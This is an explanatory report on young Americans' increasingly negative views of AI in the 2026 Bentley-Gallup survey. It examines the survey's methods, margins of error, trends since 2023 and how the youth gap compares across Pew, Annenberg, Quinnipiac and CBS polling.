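# Young Americans' negative views of AI in the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey

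## What the survey asked, whom and when

In May 2026, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 told the polling company Gallup that artificial intelligence (AI) does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all US adults. The figure for young adults was 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. It rose more between 2025 and 2026 than any other age group's, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which announced the results.

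The figures come from the Bentley-Gallup survey, a yearly poll of US adults about business and its place in society. Gallup runs it with Bentley University, a business-focused school in Waltham, Massachusetts.

### A survey about business

Bentley and Gallup began the survey in 2022 to understand people's attitudes toward businesses and to explore the influence of business in society, according to Bentley's account in *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Initiative*, from the business school accreditor AACSB. Bentley hoped that executives would act on the results. AI was not the reason for the survey, and Gallup's published findings on AI start with the 2023 round.

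The other topics in 2026 included price rises, company statements on current events and workplace diversity (Gallup, 2026). Because the AI questions were part of a survey about business, some people may have had companies in mind when they judged AI. Eight in ten respondents said that businesses had raised prices more than necessary to increase their profits, a view that could make people less favorable toward a new corporate technology. But the survey has been about business every year, so this context explains little of the change in answers.

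### Who answers

Respondents come from the Gallup Panel, a group of about 100,000 US adults who have agreed to take surveys repeatedly. Gallup recruits them by dialing random landline and cellphone numbers and by contacting households at random addresses. People can join only if invited, whereas many online polls use "opt-in" panels, which a person may sign up for after seeing an advertisement. As Gallup points out, a pollster using an opt-in panel doesn't know what chance any given person had of being in it, and survey statistics depend on knowing that chance.

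In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, Panel members answered the Bentley-Gallup questions on the web, and the 2026 round presumably worked the same way. Gallup can reach about 80,000 members by email and the rest by mail or phone, so a web survey misses people who are offline. In a set of answers about how the Panel works, Gallup (2022) warns that covering offline people is especially important when a topic may be tied to internet use, as AI may be. Few people under 30 are offline, so the omission mainly affects the results for older people. If older people without internet access are unusually wary of AI, the survey makes older Americans look a little warmer toward it than they are, and the young a little more exceptional.

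Gallup invites people to its Panel at random, but those who accept may not be a random sample. About 10% of the people it tries to recruit join, and about 40% of the members it contacts complete a typical week-long survey. So roughly 4% of the people Gallup first approached would answer a given poll, and fewer after accounting for members who have left. People under 30 leave faster than most. To counter this, Gallup pays members an average of about $5 a survey, sometimes more for groups that seldom respond, and aims some mail recruitment at households with an adult under 30.

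Gallup then weights the answers so that its samples match the population by age, gender, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, using the Current Population Survey, the federal government's monthly survey of households. If people under 30 make up a smaller share of the respondents than of the country, for example, each of their answers counts for more. Weighting can't show whether the young people who stay on a survey panel feel differently about technology from those who quit, and they might. But any such difference would have had to grow a great deal in twelve months to produce an 11-point rise, and there is no particular reason to think it did.

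### May opinions, July headlines

Gallup interviewed 3,270 adults from 4 to 11 May 2026 and published the AI results eleven weeks later, on 28 July. News coverage came after the release. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, for instance, came out on 29 July and described Americans as turning against AI "as the technology finds its way into businesses and classrooms".

Events after 11 May 2026, such as a product launch in June or a bad jobs report in July, cannot explain the answers. Gallup finished the previous round on 12 May 2025, so the natural place to look for causes of the latest rise is the year between the two rounds, though a slow-acting cause could be older.

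In early May, many students are close to the end of their courses, and some are a few weeks from looking for a first full-time job. This could affect how negative the answers are in any one round. It does not help explain the change from one round to the next, because Gallup has done the interviews at almost the same time of year since 2023.

### The harm question

The headline result comes from what this report calls the harm question. Gallup asks, "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?", using the wording printed in its full report on the previous round (Gallup, 2025). Respondents choose one of three answers: AI does more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm.

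In 2026, 39% of all adults chose "more harm", 52% chose "equal amounts" and 9% chose "more good". More than four times as many chose "more harm" as "more good".

Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes people who choose the middle answer as believing that AI has a "net neutral effect". That matches the answer's wording, but people can choose it for different reasons. One person may expect AI to cure diseases and wreck the labor market, another may think it hardly matters either way, and a third may have no opinion and choose the middle answer to be polite. The three published shares add up to 100%, with no separate share for "don't know". So the 52% who chose the middle answer are not all at ease with AI, and some of them may easily switch to "more harm" the next time Gallup asks.

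Among the public as a whole, the share answering "more harm" rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Over the same period, "equal amounts" fell from 57% to 52% and "more good" fell from 12% to 9%. Most of the net growth in negative answers therefore came from the middle group. Gallup published totals for each year's sample and did not trace individuals, so some people may have moved from "more good" to the middle while others moved from the middle to "more harm". The "more harm" share was slightly higher in 2023, at 40%.

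As printed, the question does not define artificial intelligence, so one person may be thinking of a chatbot and another of self-driving cars. It also does not specify who is harmed. It is in the present tense, but people may answer about harm they fear in the future. It does not measure strength of feeling, so a mild doubter and someone who wants to ban the technology give the same answer. A person who chooses "more harm" may also still use AI every day.

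Because the question is loosely worded, the 47% shows only that nearly half of young adults think the harms of AI, whatever they take those to be, outweigh the good. Slightly more than half chose one of the other two answers. Asking the same question in the same way each year can still reveal a change in mood.

Comparing 47% with 39% also understates the gap between generations, because the 39% includes the young adults. The cleaner measure is the youth gap, which is the share of young adults who give a negative answer about AI minus the share of adults aged 30 and over who give the same answer. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) sorts respondents into four age bands of 18 to 29, 30 to 44, 45 to 59, and 60 and older. The youngest band nearly matches the adult part of Gen Z, the generation born from 1997 to 2012. The survey doesn't include teenagers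 under 18.

### How precise the figures are

Any sample differs a little from the population by chance. The margin of error is how far that chance alone is likely to move a survey result from the true figure. It is given at 95% confidence, which means that if Gallup drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in every 100 would give a result within the margin of the true figure.

Weighting widens that range. When some people's answers count for much more than others', the result depends on fewer people than the headcount suggests, so chance affects it more. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance of the results (how much they would scatter from one sample to the next). Some pollsters publish it. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center polled 1,320 adults about AI in June and July 2026, and its *AI W38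 Topline* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.67. Those 1,320 weighted interviews were about as precise as 790 unweighted ones.

Gallup's published margins of error include the design effect. The 2025 report lists those margins for the 2023 to 2025 rounds. The 2023 sample size comes from Bentley University's *Business in Society Report*.

| Round | Interview dates | Adults interviewed | Margin of error for all adults |
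|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8–15 May | 5,458 | ±1.8 points |
| 2024 | 29 April–6 May | 5,835 | ±2.1 points |
| 2025 | 5–12 May | 3,007 | ±2.8 points |
| 2026 | 4–11 May | 3,270 | between ±2 and ±3 points (estimate) |

The 2024 round had a wider margin of error than the 2023 round despite having more respondents, so weighting must have reduced precision more that year. The estimated margin for 2026 is based on the assumption that the design effect was within the range of the earlier rounds. Under that assumption, the eight-point rise among all adults is much larger than chance would normally produce.

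The margin of error for young adults is probably at least twice that for the whole sample, because they make up only about a fifth of the adult population. Gallup's article on the AI results does not give the number of 18- to 29-year-olds interviewed, so a more exact figure would be guesswork. A change of two or three points among young adults from one year to the next means very little, but a change of eleven points is much harder to attribute to chance.

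The margin of error covers only sampling chance. Gallup routinely cautions that question wording and the practical difficulties of conducting surveys can also introduce error, and no one can calculate a margin for that.

### No question about reasons

Gallup's article reports no question about why people think AI does more harm than good, so any explanation of the youth gap is an inference from other evidence.

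The survey format allows questions about people's reasons. In the 2025 round, Gallup asked people who cared about buying American-made goods to pick up to three main reasons, and 71% picked support for American jobs and workers. The closest item on AI, from 2024, asked respondents to choose from Gallup's list of steps that businesses could take to reduce concern about the technology. Transparency about how companies use AI came first, with 57%. But choosing a remedy doesn't show why someone is concerned, because people may want transparency about AI for many reasons.

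In 2024, 88% of the respondents who saw more harm than good in AI expected it to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, and 55% did not trust businesses at all to use it responsibly. Among those who saw more good than harm, the figures were 59% and 16%. A poor opinion of AI therefore goes together with fear for jobs and, more strongly, with distrust of companies. It is unclear whether people dislike AI because they distrust companies, or distrust the companies that sell AI because they already dislike it. Expecting job losses is not enough to make someone choose "more harm", since most of those who saw more good than harm expected them too.

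On the web page for Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), Marco Marabelli, a professor of computer information systems there, offers possible reasons for young people's views. Marabelli suggests that students and young professionals fear for their future if companies use AI in place of people, and adds that young people care more about the environment than older people do and that data centers use large amounts of electricity and water. These comments accompany a figure on trust in businesses, not the question about harm, and are Marabelli's interpretation rather than answers respondents gave Gallup.

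## How young adults compare with older adults and with earlier years

Young adults' dislike of AI is recent. In May 2023, they were less likely than the public as a whole to say that AI did more harm than good. Three years later, the share of young adults who said so had risen 17 points, while the national share had barely changed.

| Round | Young adults | All adults | Adults aged 30 and over (estimate) | Youth gap (estimate) |
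|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | 40% | 42% | −12 points |
| 2024 | 27% | 31% | 32% | −5 points |
| 2025 | 36% | 31% | 30% | +6 points |
| 2026 | 47% | 39% | 37% | +10 points |

The figures for young adults and all adults come from Gallup. The estimates for people aged 30 and over assume that young adults make up a fifth of the adult population. In 2026, for example, the figure was 47% for young adults and 39% for all adults. Young adults account for 9.4 points of the national figure (a fifth of 47), and older adults account for the other 29.6. Dividing 29.6 by 0.8, the older group's share of the population, gives an estimate of 37% for that group and a youth gap of 10 points.

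Gallup rounds its percentages, so the estimated gap could be off by about a point in either direction. The assumed population share matters less, since the 2026 gap would still round to 10 points if young adults were 18% or 22% of all adults.

Another question from the survey provides a check on the method, because Gallup (2023) published its 2023 results for each age band. That year, 66% of young adults and 75% of all adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of 77% for people aged 30 and over. The published figures for the three older bands were 72%, 79% and 80%, which average 77%.

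### How the youth gap changed direction

In 2023, young adults were less negative about AI than older adults, by around 12 points on the harm question. They also rated its abilities more highly. For example, 82% thought AI was at least as good as a person at customizing what people see online, the highest share of any age group. Bentley University (2023) described younger people as more likely than their peers "to believe in the future of AI" when it announced that year's results.

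Differences in racial mix explain little of that early gap. White adults were more negative about AI in 2023 than Black or Asian adults, and they make up a larger share of older Americans than of younger ones. But the widest difference between racial groups was about 11 points, so a somewhat different mix would move an age group's figure by a point or two.

A year later the national figure had dropped from 40% to 31%, and most of the change came from people over 30. According to Gallup (2024), the "more harm" share fell by at least seven points in every older age group. It fell most among people aged 45 to 59, from 47% to 34%. Among young adults it fell only from 30% to 27%. The 2023 survey took place about five months after ChatGPT was released. Older people may have been reacting to something new and alarming, then calmed down when their lives went on much as before, though this is only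 a guess.

In 2025 the national figure stayed at 31%, but the young adults' figure rose to 36%, overtaking the estimate for everyone else, which slipped to 30%. In its report on that round, Gallup noted that young adults were now the age group most likely to see more harm than good, and that skepticism tended to decline with age. Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI* raised the possibility of a "generation gap".

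The same Gallup report says adults over 30 "remain less worried than younger Americans". The word "remain" is wrong because, by Gallup's own figures, the over-30s as a group were more worried than young adults in both earlier rounds.

Between 2023 and 2025, young adults went from being 12 points less negative about AI than people over 30 to being 6 points more negative, a shift of about 19 points. Roughly two-thirds of that shift came from people over 30 becoming less negative, and a third from young adults becoming more negative. An explanation that covers only what upset young adults would therefore miss most of the change up to 2025. A full explanation would also need to cover why whatever reassured older people did not reassure young adults.

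In 2026, unlike the year before, both groups became more negative. The young adults' figure rose by 11 points and the estimate for people over 30 rose by about 7. Young adults are only a fifth of the population, so their rise accounts for about 2 of the 8 points by which the national figure went up, and most of the increase came from people over 30.

The 47% among young adults could fall. The figure for people aged 45 to 59 was also 47% in 2023, and it dropped 13 points within a year. Young adults may not follow the same path, particularly as their figure has now risen twice in a row.

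### How much could be chance

A rough calculation can estimate the margin of error for young adults, and some claims about them are better supported than others after accounting for it.

For an unweighted random sample of *n* people, of whom a proportion *p* give a certain answer, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A simple random sample of 3,007 people, the number interviewed in 2025, would have a margin of error of ±1.8 points with a *p* of 50%. Gallup's published margin for that round is ±2.8 points, about 1.57 times as wide. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 2.5.

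Suppose, for illustration, that Gallup interviewed 400 young adults in each round. A fifth of 3,007 would be about 600, but people under 30 are harder to keep on a survey panel, so 400 seems more cautious. Dividing 400 by the design effect leaves the equivalent of about 160 unweighted interviews. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is then about 3.8 points for the 36% recorded in 2025 and 3.9 points for the 47% recorded in 2026.

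A comparison of two rounds carries the chance error of both. The errors combine as √(3.8² + 3.9²), or about 5.4 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of nearly 11 points. On these assumptions, the 11-point rise is about the largest that chance would normally produce if young adults' views had not changed.

The margin of error depends on the assumed number of respondents. It would be about 12 points with 300 young adults in each round and about 9 with 600. The design effect may also be smaller among young adults than in the whole sample, because some of the weighting corrects the balance between age groups and doesn't affect the balance within the youngest group. With a design effect of 1.5, the margin for 400 respondents would fall to about 8 points, and the 11-point rise would probably not be due to sampling error alone.

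The table shows several comparisons on the harm question under the more cautious assumptions of 400 young adults per round and a design effect of about 2.5.

| Comparison | Result | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Change among young adults, 2025 to 2026 | +11 points | ±11 |
| Change among young adults, 2024 to 2026 | +20 points | ±10 |
| Change among young adults, 2023 to 2026 | +17 points | ±10 |
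| Youth gap in 2023 | −12 points | ±7 |
| Youth gap in 2024 | −5 points | ±7 |
| Youth gap in 2025 | +6 points | ±8 |
| Youth gap in 2026 | +10 points | ±8 |
| Young adults' rise minus older adults' rise, 2025 to 2026 | +4 points | ±11 |
| Young adults' rise minus older adults' rise, 2024 to 2026 | +15 points | ±11 |

The 20-point rise since 2024 is about twice its margin of error, so it is reliable even if the survey had well under 400 young respondents. The reversal between age groups is also reliable. Young adults were less negative than older adults in 2023 and more negative in 2026, but the timing of the change is less certain. The gaps in 2024 and 2025 are both small enough to be chance, so young adults could have become the more negative group a year earlier or later than the published percentages suggest.

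Gallup reports that the 11-point rise among young adults was the largest of any age group. This is true of the people it interviewed, but the evidence that it is true of the country is much weaker. The estimated rise among people over 30 was only about 4 points smaller, and the margin of error on that difference is around 11 points. Young adults are also probably the smallest of Gallup's four age groups, and results for smaller groups vary more from year to year. Even if every age group had become more negative by the same amount, the youngest would have been the most likely to show the largest rise. There is better evidence that young adults' views changed more than older people's over the two years from 2024.

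### Trust in businesses

Gallup also asks how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Young adults did not stand out on this question until 2026. In 2023, trust was low in every age group. In 2025, 30% of young adults and 31% of all adults said they trusted businesses "some" or "a lot", while 29% of young adults and 28% of all adults had no trust at all.

The share of young adults who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, trust fell only from 31% to 27%. Bentley University reports that 79% of young adults don't trust businesses to use AI responsibly, the highest share of any age group.

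| Answer | Young adults, 2025 | Young adults, 2026 | Aged 30 and over, 2025 (estimate) | Aged 30 and over, 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 36% | 47% | 30% | 37% |
| Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly | 30% | 20% | 31% | 29% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 62% | 75% | 76% | 80% |

The loss of trust was much more concentrated among young adults than the shift on the harm question. The estimates in the table show that trust fell by only two or three points among people over 30. Young adults are a fifth of the population but account for about half of the national decline. With 400 respondents in each round, the margin of error is about 9 points for the 10-point fall in their trust and about 10 points for the 12-point rise in outright distrust, so both changes are only slightly larger than their margins of error.

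Among young adults, distrust of businesses' use of AI and the view that AI does more harm than good moved together only in the latest year, so distrust may not fully explain that view. Between 2024 and 2025, trust in businesses' use of AI rose in every major demographic group, according to Gallup's report on the 2025 round, while the share of young adults who saw more harm than good rose by nine points. That rise is slightly smaller than its margin of error, so it is weak evidence.

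An explanation for one year's change in this survey may not hold the next year. After trust rose in 2025, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley, reasonably suggested that firsthand experience of AI, better technology and more positive uses had probably all helped. Trust fell in 2026, even though Gallup found that people in every age group felt more familiar with AI than they had a year earlier.

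### Expected job losses

Young adults are less pessimistic than older adults about AI's effect on jobs. Gallup asks whether AI will increase, reduce or have no effect on the total number of jobs in the United States over the next ten years. In every round with published figures for young adults, they have been less likely than the public as a whole to expect a reduction.

In 2023, young adults were already less likely than older adults to expect fewer jobs (66%, compared with 80% of people aged 60 and older). This difference is a little more surprising because many people in their late teens and early twenties have not yet finished a degree, and adults without a bachelor's degree were more likely to expect job losses than those with one (80%, compared with 68%).

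In 2025, 62% of young adults expected AI to cause job losses, slightly fewer than two years before. Another 14% thought AI would add jobs, compared with 6% to 9% of people in the older age groups. Gallup noted at the time that the age group most hopeful about jobs was also the most likely to say that AI did more harm than good. Young adults' negative views of AI by the spring of 2025 therefore probably did not come from a belief that the country would soon run short of work.

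By May 2026, the share of young adults expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs had risen 13 points to 75%, and the share expecting more jobs had fallen from 14% to 5%. About 20% expected no effect, down from about 24%. Most of the net rise in pessimism therefore corresponds to the drop in the share expecting more jobs, and the rest to the drop in the share expecting no effect. There is stronger statistical evidence for these changes than for the 11-point rise on the harm question. With 400 respondents in each round, the margin of error is about 10 points for the 13-point rise and about 6 points for the nine-point fall.

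Young adults remained less pessimistic than people over 30 about AI's effect on jobs, but the gap narrowed from 14 points to 5, according to the estimates in the table. In 2026, 79% of all adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as did 84% of people aged 45 to 59, up nine points from a year earlier.

Young adults are therefore more likely than older adults to see AI as harmful and to distrust businesses, but less likely to expect job losses. Job expectations alone cannot explain the age gap in perceived harm, because older adults expect losses more often yet see less harm. Growing pessimism about jobs could still have contributed to the increase in perceived harm among young adults, since both rose between 2025 and 2026.

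Gallup also asked about the whole country rather than respondents' own jobs. A 62-year-old may be sure that AI will eliminate millions of jobs but expect to retire before it affects theirs, while a 22-year-old may think total employment will hold up but still worry about finding a first job. Gallup would count the older person as the more pessimistic of the two, even though the younger one has more to lose.

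All of these measures moved in the same direction for young adults in 2026, and young adults are also the group most critical of advertisements made with AI. The same people answered all the questions, so the results do not confirm one another independently. If Gallup happened to reach an unusually negative set of young adults that May, all of their answers would have reflected it. Agreement between different samples is better evidence, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern is also rising among young adults in Pew Research Center polling.

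### Age, generation and timing

Suppose the pattern is real. It could still have come about in several ways, which matter for whether it will last.

Researchers who study changes in opinion distinguish between age, generation and period effects. An age effect comes from being at a particular stage of life, such as studying or looking for a first job, and fades as people get older. A generation effect comes from growing up at a particular time and persists as people age. A period effect comes from events that affect people of all ages at once, such as a recession or a new technology.

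Separating these effects is difficult because a person's year of birth and age together roughly fix the year of the interview. Someone born in January 2000 who is 26 in May must be answering in 2026. Researchers cannot compare that person with someone born at the same time and interviewed on the same date but ten years older. With enough rounds and age groups, statisticians can make progress, but only by adding an assumption from outside the data, such as that one of the effects is zero. Four yearly rounds also provide little data for this analysis.

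The people in Gallup's youngest age band also change over time. The young adults of May 2023 were born between 1993 and 2005, and those of May 2026 between 1996 and 2008. People who were 27 to 29 in 2023 had moved into the next band by 2026, and people who had been 15 to 17 had taken their place. The newcomers had ChatGPT available for part of high school, while most of those who left the band never had it during their education. The band may have become more negative because its members changed, without anyone changing their mind.

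Turnover in the 18-to-29 age group is very unlikely to explain the rise in "more harm" answers from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The 2023 and 2026 groups share about nine of their twelve birth years. If people born in those nine years had stayed at 30%, 98% of the newcomers would have had to answer "more harm" to bring the average up to 47%. Turnover also can't fully explain the 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026, because only about a twelfth of the group is replaced each year. Even if everyone who turned 30 between those two surveys had rejected the "more harm" answer, and everyone who turned 18 had chosen it, the figure would have risen by only about 8 points. Unless the rise was partly a sampling accident, some people who were already young adults in 2025 must have become more negative.

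Youth alone cannot explain the change either. Gallup compares people of the same ages every year, so if being young always had the same effect, the figure would stay the same. Young adults in 2023 also included students and first-time job seekers, but they were less negative than older adults. A fixed trait of Gen Z also cannot explain the change alone, since most of the young adults interviewed in 2023 already belonged to that generation.

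The remaining explanation is that events since 2024 affected young adults more than other people. Young adults may have been more susceptible because of their stage of life. Someone who blames AI for a fruitless job search at 22 could think better of it at 35, with a steady job. Or the reason may be their generation, if people who encountered AI in their schoolwork and on social media formed a lasting dislike of it there. The published Bentley-Gallup percentages fit both possibilities equally well.

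The generational and age explanations lead to different predictions. By 2038, all of 2026's young adults will be between 30 and 41. If they are still unusually negative about AI, the generational explanation will look stronger. If they have become less negative and a new set of 18- to 29-year-olds is the most negative group, the cause is more likely to be their age. Gallup could learn something sooner by asking the same Panel members the harm question every year and tracking how their answers change as they finish their studies, find work or turn 30.

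## Whether other surveys find the same gap

Other surveys also find that young Americans have become more negative about AI since 2024. They differ on whether young people are now more negative than older people, and the result depends heavily on the question asked.

Wording also affects results for the public as a whole. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. But many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one, and only 9% chose the positive answer in Pew's and Gallup's surveys. The youth gap changes whenever a wording affects younger and older people by different amounts.

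### Broad questions about AI

In the first half of 2026, three other organizations asked Americans for an overall view of AI and published the answers by age. In February, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research group, asked whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, and published the results in *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026). In June, Pew (2026) asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned or more excited, and Park broke the answers down by age.

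The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March, and again in June and July, what impact AI would have on the United States over ten years. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 adults in March and asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac's youngest group, adults born from 1997 to 2008, covers nearly the same ages as Gallup's 18- to 29-year-olds.

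The estimates for people aged 30 and over use the same method as before.

| Survey in 2026 | Negative answer | Young adults | Aged 30 and over (estimate) | Youth gap (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Negative impact on the US | 53% | 39% | +14 points |
| Gallup, May | AI does more harm than good | 47% | 37% | +10 points |
| Pew Research Center, February | Negative impact on society | 48% | 38% | +10 points |
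| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Negative impact on the US | 47% | 38% | +9 points |
| Park, for Pew, June | More concerned than excited | 55% | 51% | +4 points |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More harm than good in daily life | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

The gap is 9 points or more when people judge AI's effects on the country, on society or in general, but small or absent when they describe their own feelings or daily lives.

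Annenberg's two results count as roughly one piece of evidence, because 1,241 people answered both surveys. Only 213 of the summer respondents were under 30, which gives that group a margin of error of about 9 points, so the fall from 53% to 47% could be chance. Annenberg also found that negative expectations declined gradually with age, with no sharp drop at 30. In the summer, 42% of people aged 30 to 49 expected a negative impact, as did 40% of those aged 50 to 64 and 30% of those 65 and over.

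Across its two waves, Annenberg also asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, from the economy to children's safety online. Young adults were more negative than people aged 65 and over in every area. Even on medical research, where most Americans expect AI to help, 25% of young adults expected a negative effect, compared with 9% of the oldest group. This pattern suggests that young adults dislike AI in general, as well as having particular complaints about it.

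### People who are not sure

Older people are more likely to have no opinion about AI's future, which lowers the share of them counted as negative and makes the young look more negative by comparison. In Pew's February survey, 21% of people aged 65 and over were not sure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of young adults.

One way to correct for this is to count only respondents who had a view. Among young adults, 92% had a view and 48% were negative, so 52% of those with a view were negative (48 divided by 92).

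| Age | Negative for society | Not sure | Negative, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 8% | 52% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 12% | 44% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 12% | 43% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 21% | 44% |

The difference between the youngest and oldest groups shrinks from 13 points to 8. The three older groups are almost equally negative, although they had seemed steadily less negative with age. The overall youth gap falls only from about 10 points to 8.

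The correction assumes that unsure people would divide the same way as others their age, which they may not. But for the oldest group to match the young, about four in five of its unsure members would have to be negative, compared with fewer than half of its members who have a view.

The age gap is less clear when people are asked how AI will affect them personally. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) describes young adults as the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them, at 37%, compared with 28% of people aged 65 and over. However, 29% of the oldest group were not sure. Among people with a view, the figures are 42% and 39%, a difference of only 3 points. Young adults are still about 6 or 7 points more likely than people aged 30 to 64 to expect AI to be bad for them.

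Older people with no opinion may widen the Bentley-Gallup youth gap in the same way by choosing the middle answer. If the effect were as large as in Pew's survey, it would account for about 2 of the gap's 10 points.

### Concern since 2021

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021, two years before Gallup's first published AI results. The question offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", but no "not sure" option. The 2021 wording was slightly different.

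| Pew survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Youth gap (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | −8 points |
| December 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | −11 points |
| July–August 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | −13 points |
| August 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | −15 points |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | −4 points |
| June 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | +4 points |

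Young adults were the least concerned group in every survey up to 2025. By June 2026 they had caught up with every age group except people aged 65 and over, who were still a little more concerned. If Pew interviewed about 400 people under 30, the margin of error for that group would be around 5 points, so the 4-point youth gap in the last row could easily be due to chance.

The change over time is much clearer. In Pew's surveys, concern among young adults rose 16 points in two years, about twice what chance would normally produce with 400 respondents in each survey. The Bentley-Gallup figure for young adults rose 20 points over nearly the same period. Pew interviews members of its own panel, so an unusual sample at Gallup cannot explain the rise Pew found.

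Pew's results also suggest that young adults' views worsened more than other people's in the latest year, which the Bentley-Gallup survey leaves uncertain. In Pew's surveys, concern among people over 30 stayed at about 51% between 2025 and 2026, while concern among young adults rose by 8 points. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Young adults are the most negative age group on Pew's February question but not on its June one, mostly because of how people aged 65 and over answered. In June, 59% of that older group felt more concerned than excited about AI, but in February only 35% expected it to harm society. An older person can find AI unsettling without claiming to know how it will turn out, and would count as concerned in June but probably as unsure in February.

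### Why Quinnipiac found no gap

Quinnipiac's March result is the hardest to reconcile with Gallup's because the two questions look so similar, with both asking about more harm than good. Yet 55% of Gen Z adults gave Quinnipiac the negative answer, the same share as the whole public and slightly less than the 58% of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964).

Among people with an opinion, Gen Z adults are slightly less negative than average, at 60% compared with 62%, so leaving out people without an opinion doesn't produce the same gap.

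The words "day-to-day" in Quinnipiac's question are a likelier cause of its different result than the lack of a middle answer. Pew's respondents also differed less by age about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society, at least when young adults are compared with the oldest group. Without a middle answer, people who might have told Gallup "equal amounts" had to take a side or decline to answer, which could have narrowed the age gap if older people in the middle lean toward harm. But the Pew and Annenberg questions on AI's overall impact do have a middle answer, and young adults are still the most negative group in both after excluding everyone who chose it.

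Chance may also have played a part. If Quinnipiac reached about 250 Gen Z adults, the margin of error on its youth gap is about 9 points, so the true gap could be several points above zero.

On some narrower subjects, Quinnipiac did find large age gaps. In March, 58% of Gen Z adults opposed the military's use of AI for surveillance, compared with 36% of baby boomers. Even on a single subject, though, whether a gap appears can depend on how the question is worded. In April, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 58% of people aged 18 to 34 thought AI helped students avoid learning rather than learn, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. But when Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm than good in education, similar shares of Gen Z adults (68%), millennials (66%) and Generation X (67%) said it would.

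### Conflicting polls on jobs

Polls differ on which age group is most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In March, Quinnipiac found that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation. Two months later, a YouGov poll of 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026) found that people under 30 were the least likely to expect job losses.

| Survey in 2026 | Subject of the question | Young adults expecting losses or harm | Aged 30 and over (estimate) | Youth gap (estimate) |
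|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, May | Number of jobs available in the US | 57% | 67% | −10 points |
| Gallup, May | Number of US jobs over 10 years | 75% | 80% | −5 points |
| Park, for Pew, June | More or fewer US jobs over 20 years | 73% | 70% | +3 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on employment and jobs over 10 years | 69% | 55% | +14 points |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Number of job opportunities for people | 81% | 67% | +14 points |

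Sampling error is too small to explain a 24-point range. The pollsters' age bands don't explain it either. The youngest group is almost the same in all five surveys, and although the pollsters divide older people differently, the table combines everyone over 30.

The subject of the question fits the pattern better. Young adults were the most pessimistic group when pollsters asked about job opportunities or the impact on employment, but they were less pessimistic than older people, or about equally so, when asked how many jobs there would be. That would make sense if young adults worry more about finding work than about total employment. Respondents could also take "impact on employment" to include worse pay or duller work. Five surveys that differ in several ways cannot prove this, but it would explain why the result among people over 30 was 67% in both the CBS and Quinnipiac polls while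 the results among young adults were very different.

The CBS sample may account for some of the difference. It came from YouGov's opt-in panel, whereas the other four organizations start from random samples. Among people under 30, 21% told CBS that AI would increase the number of jobs. Only 5% of young adults said this to Gallup a few days earlier, and only 4% of Gen Z adults said it to Quinnipiac in March.

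Some people click through online surveys without reading them, and random clicks would spread answers evenly over the three options. The CBS results contain a hint of this. People under 30 were less likely than older people to say that AI companies want to replace workers, but also less likely to say that they want to advance science and medicine, so their answers were closer to an even split on both the negative and the positive item. Real uncertainty would produce the same pattern. Careless clicking can't be the main explanation, because more than half of the young respondents would have had to answer at random to turn Gallup's 5% into 21%.

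CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) suggests that young people foresee fewer job losses because they are more familiar with AI. Familiarity cannot easily explain both this result and Quinnipiac's, in which Gen Z respondents also reported knowing more about AI than older generations did but were the most pessimistic. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, described fluency with AI and optimism about jobs as "moving in opposite directions".

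The trend is clearer than the levels. According to Park, the share of young adults expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. The share rose 8 points among people aged 30 to 49 and 3 to 5 points among older people. As in Gallup's polling, young adults started out more hopeful than their elders, and their views moved closer to those of older adults.

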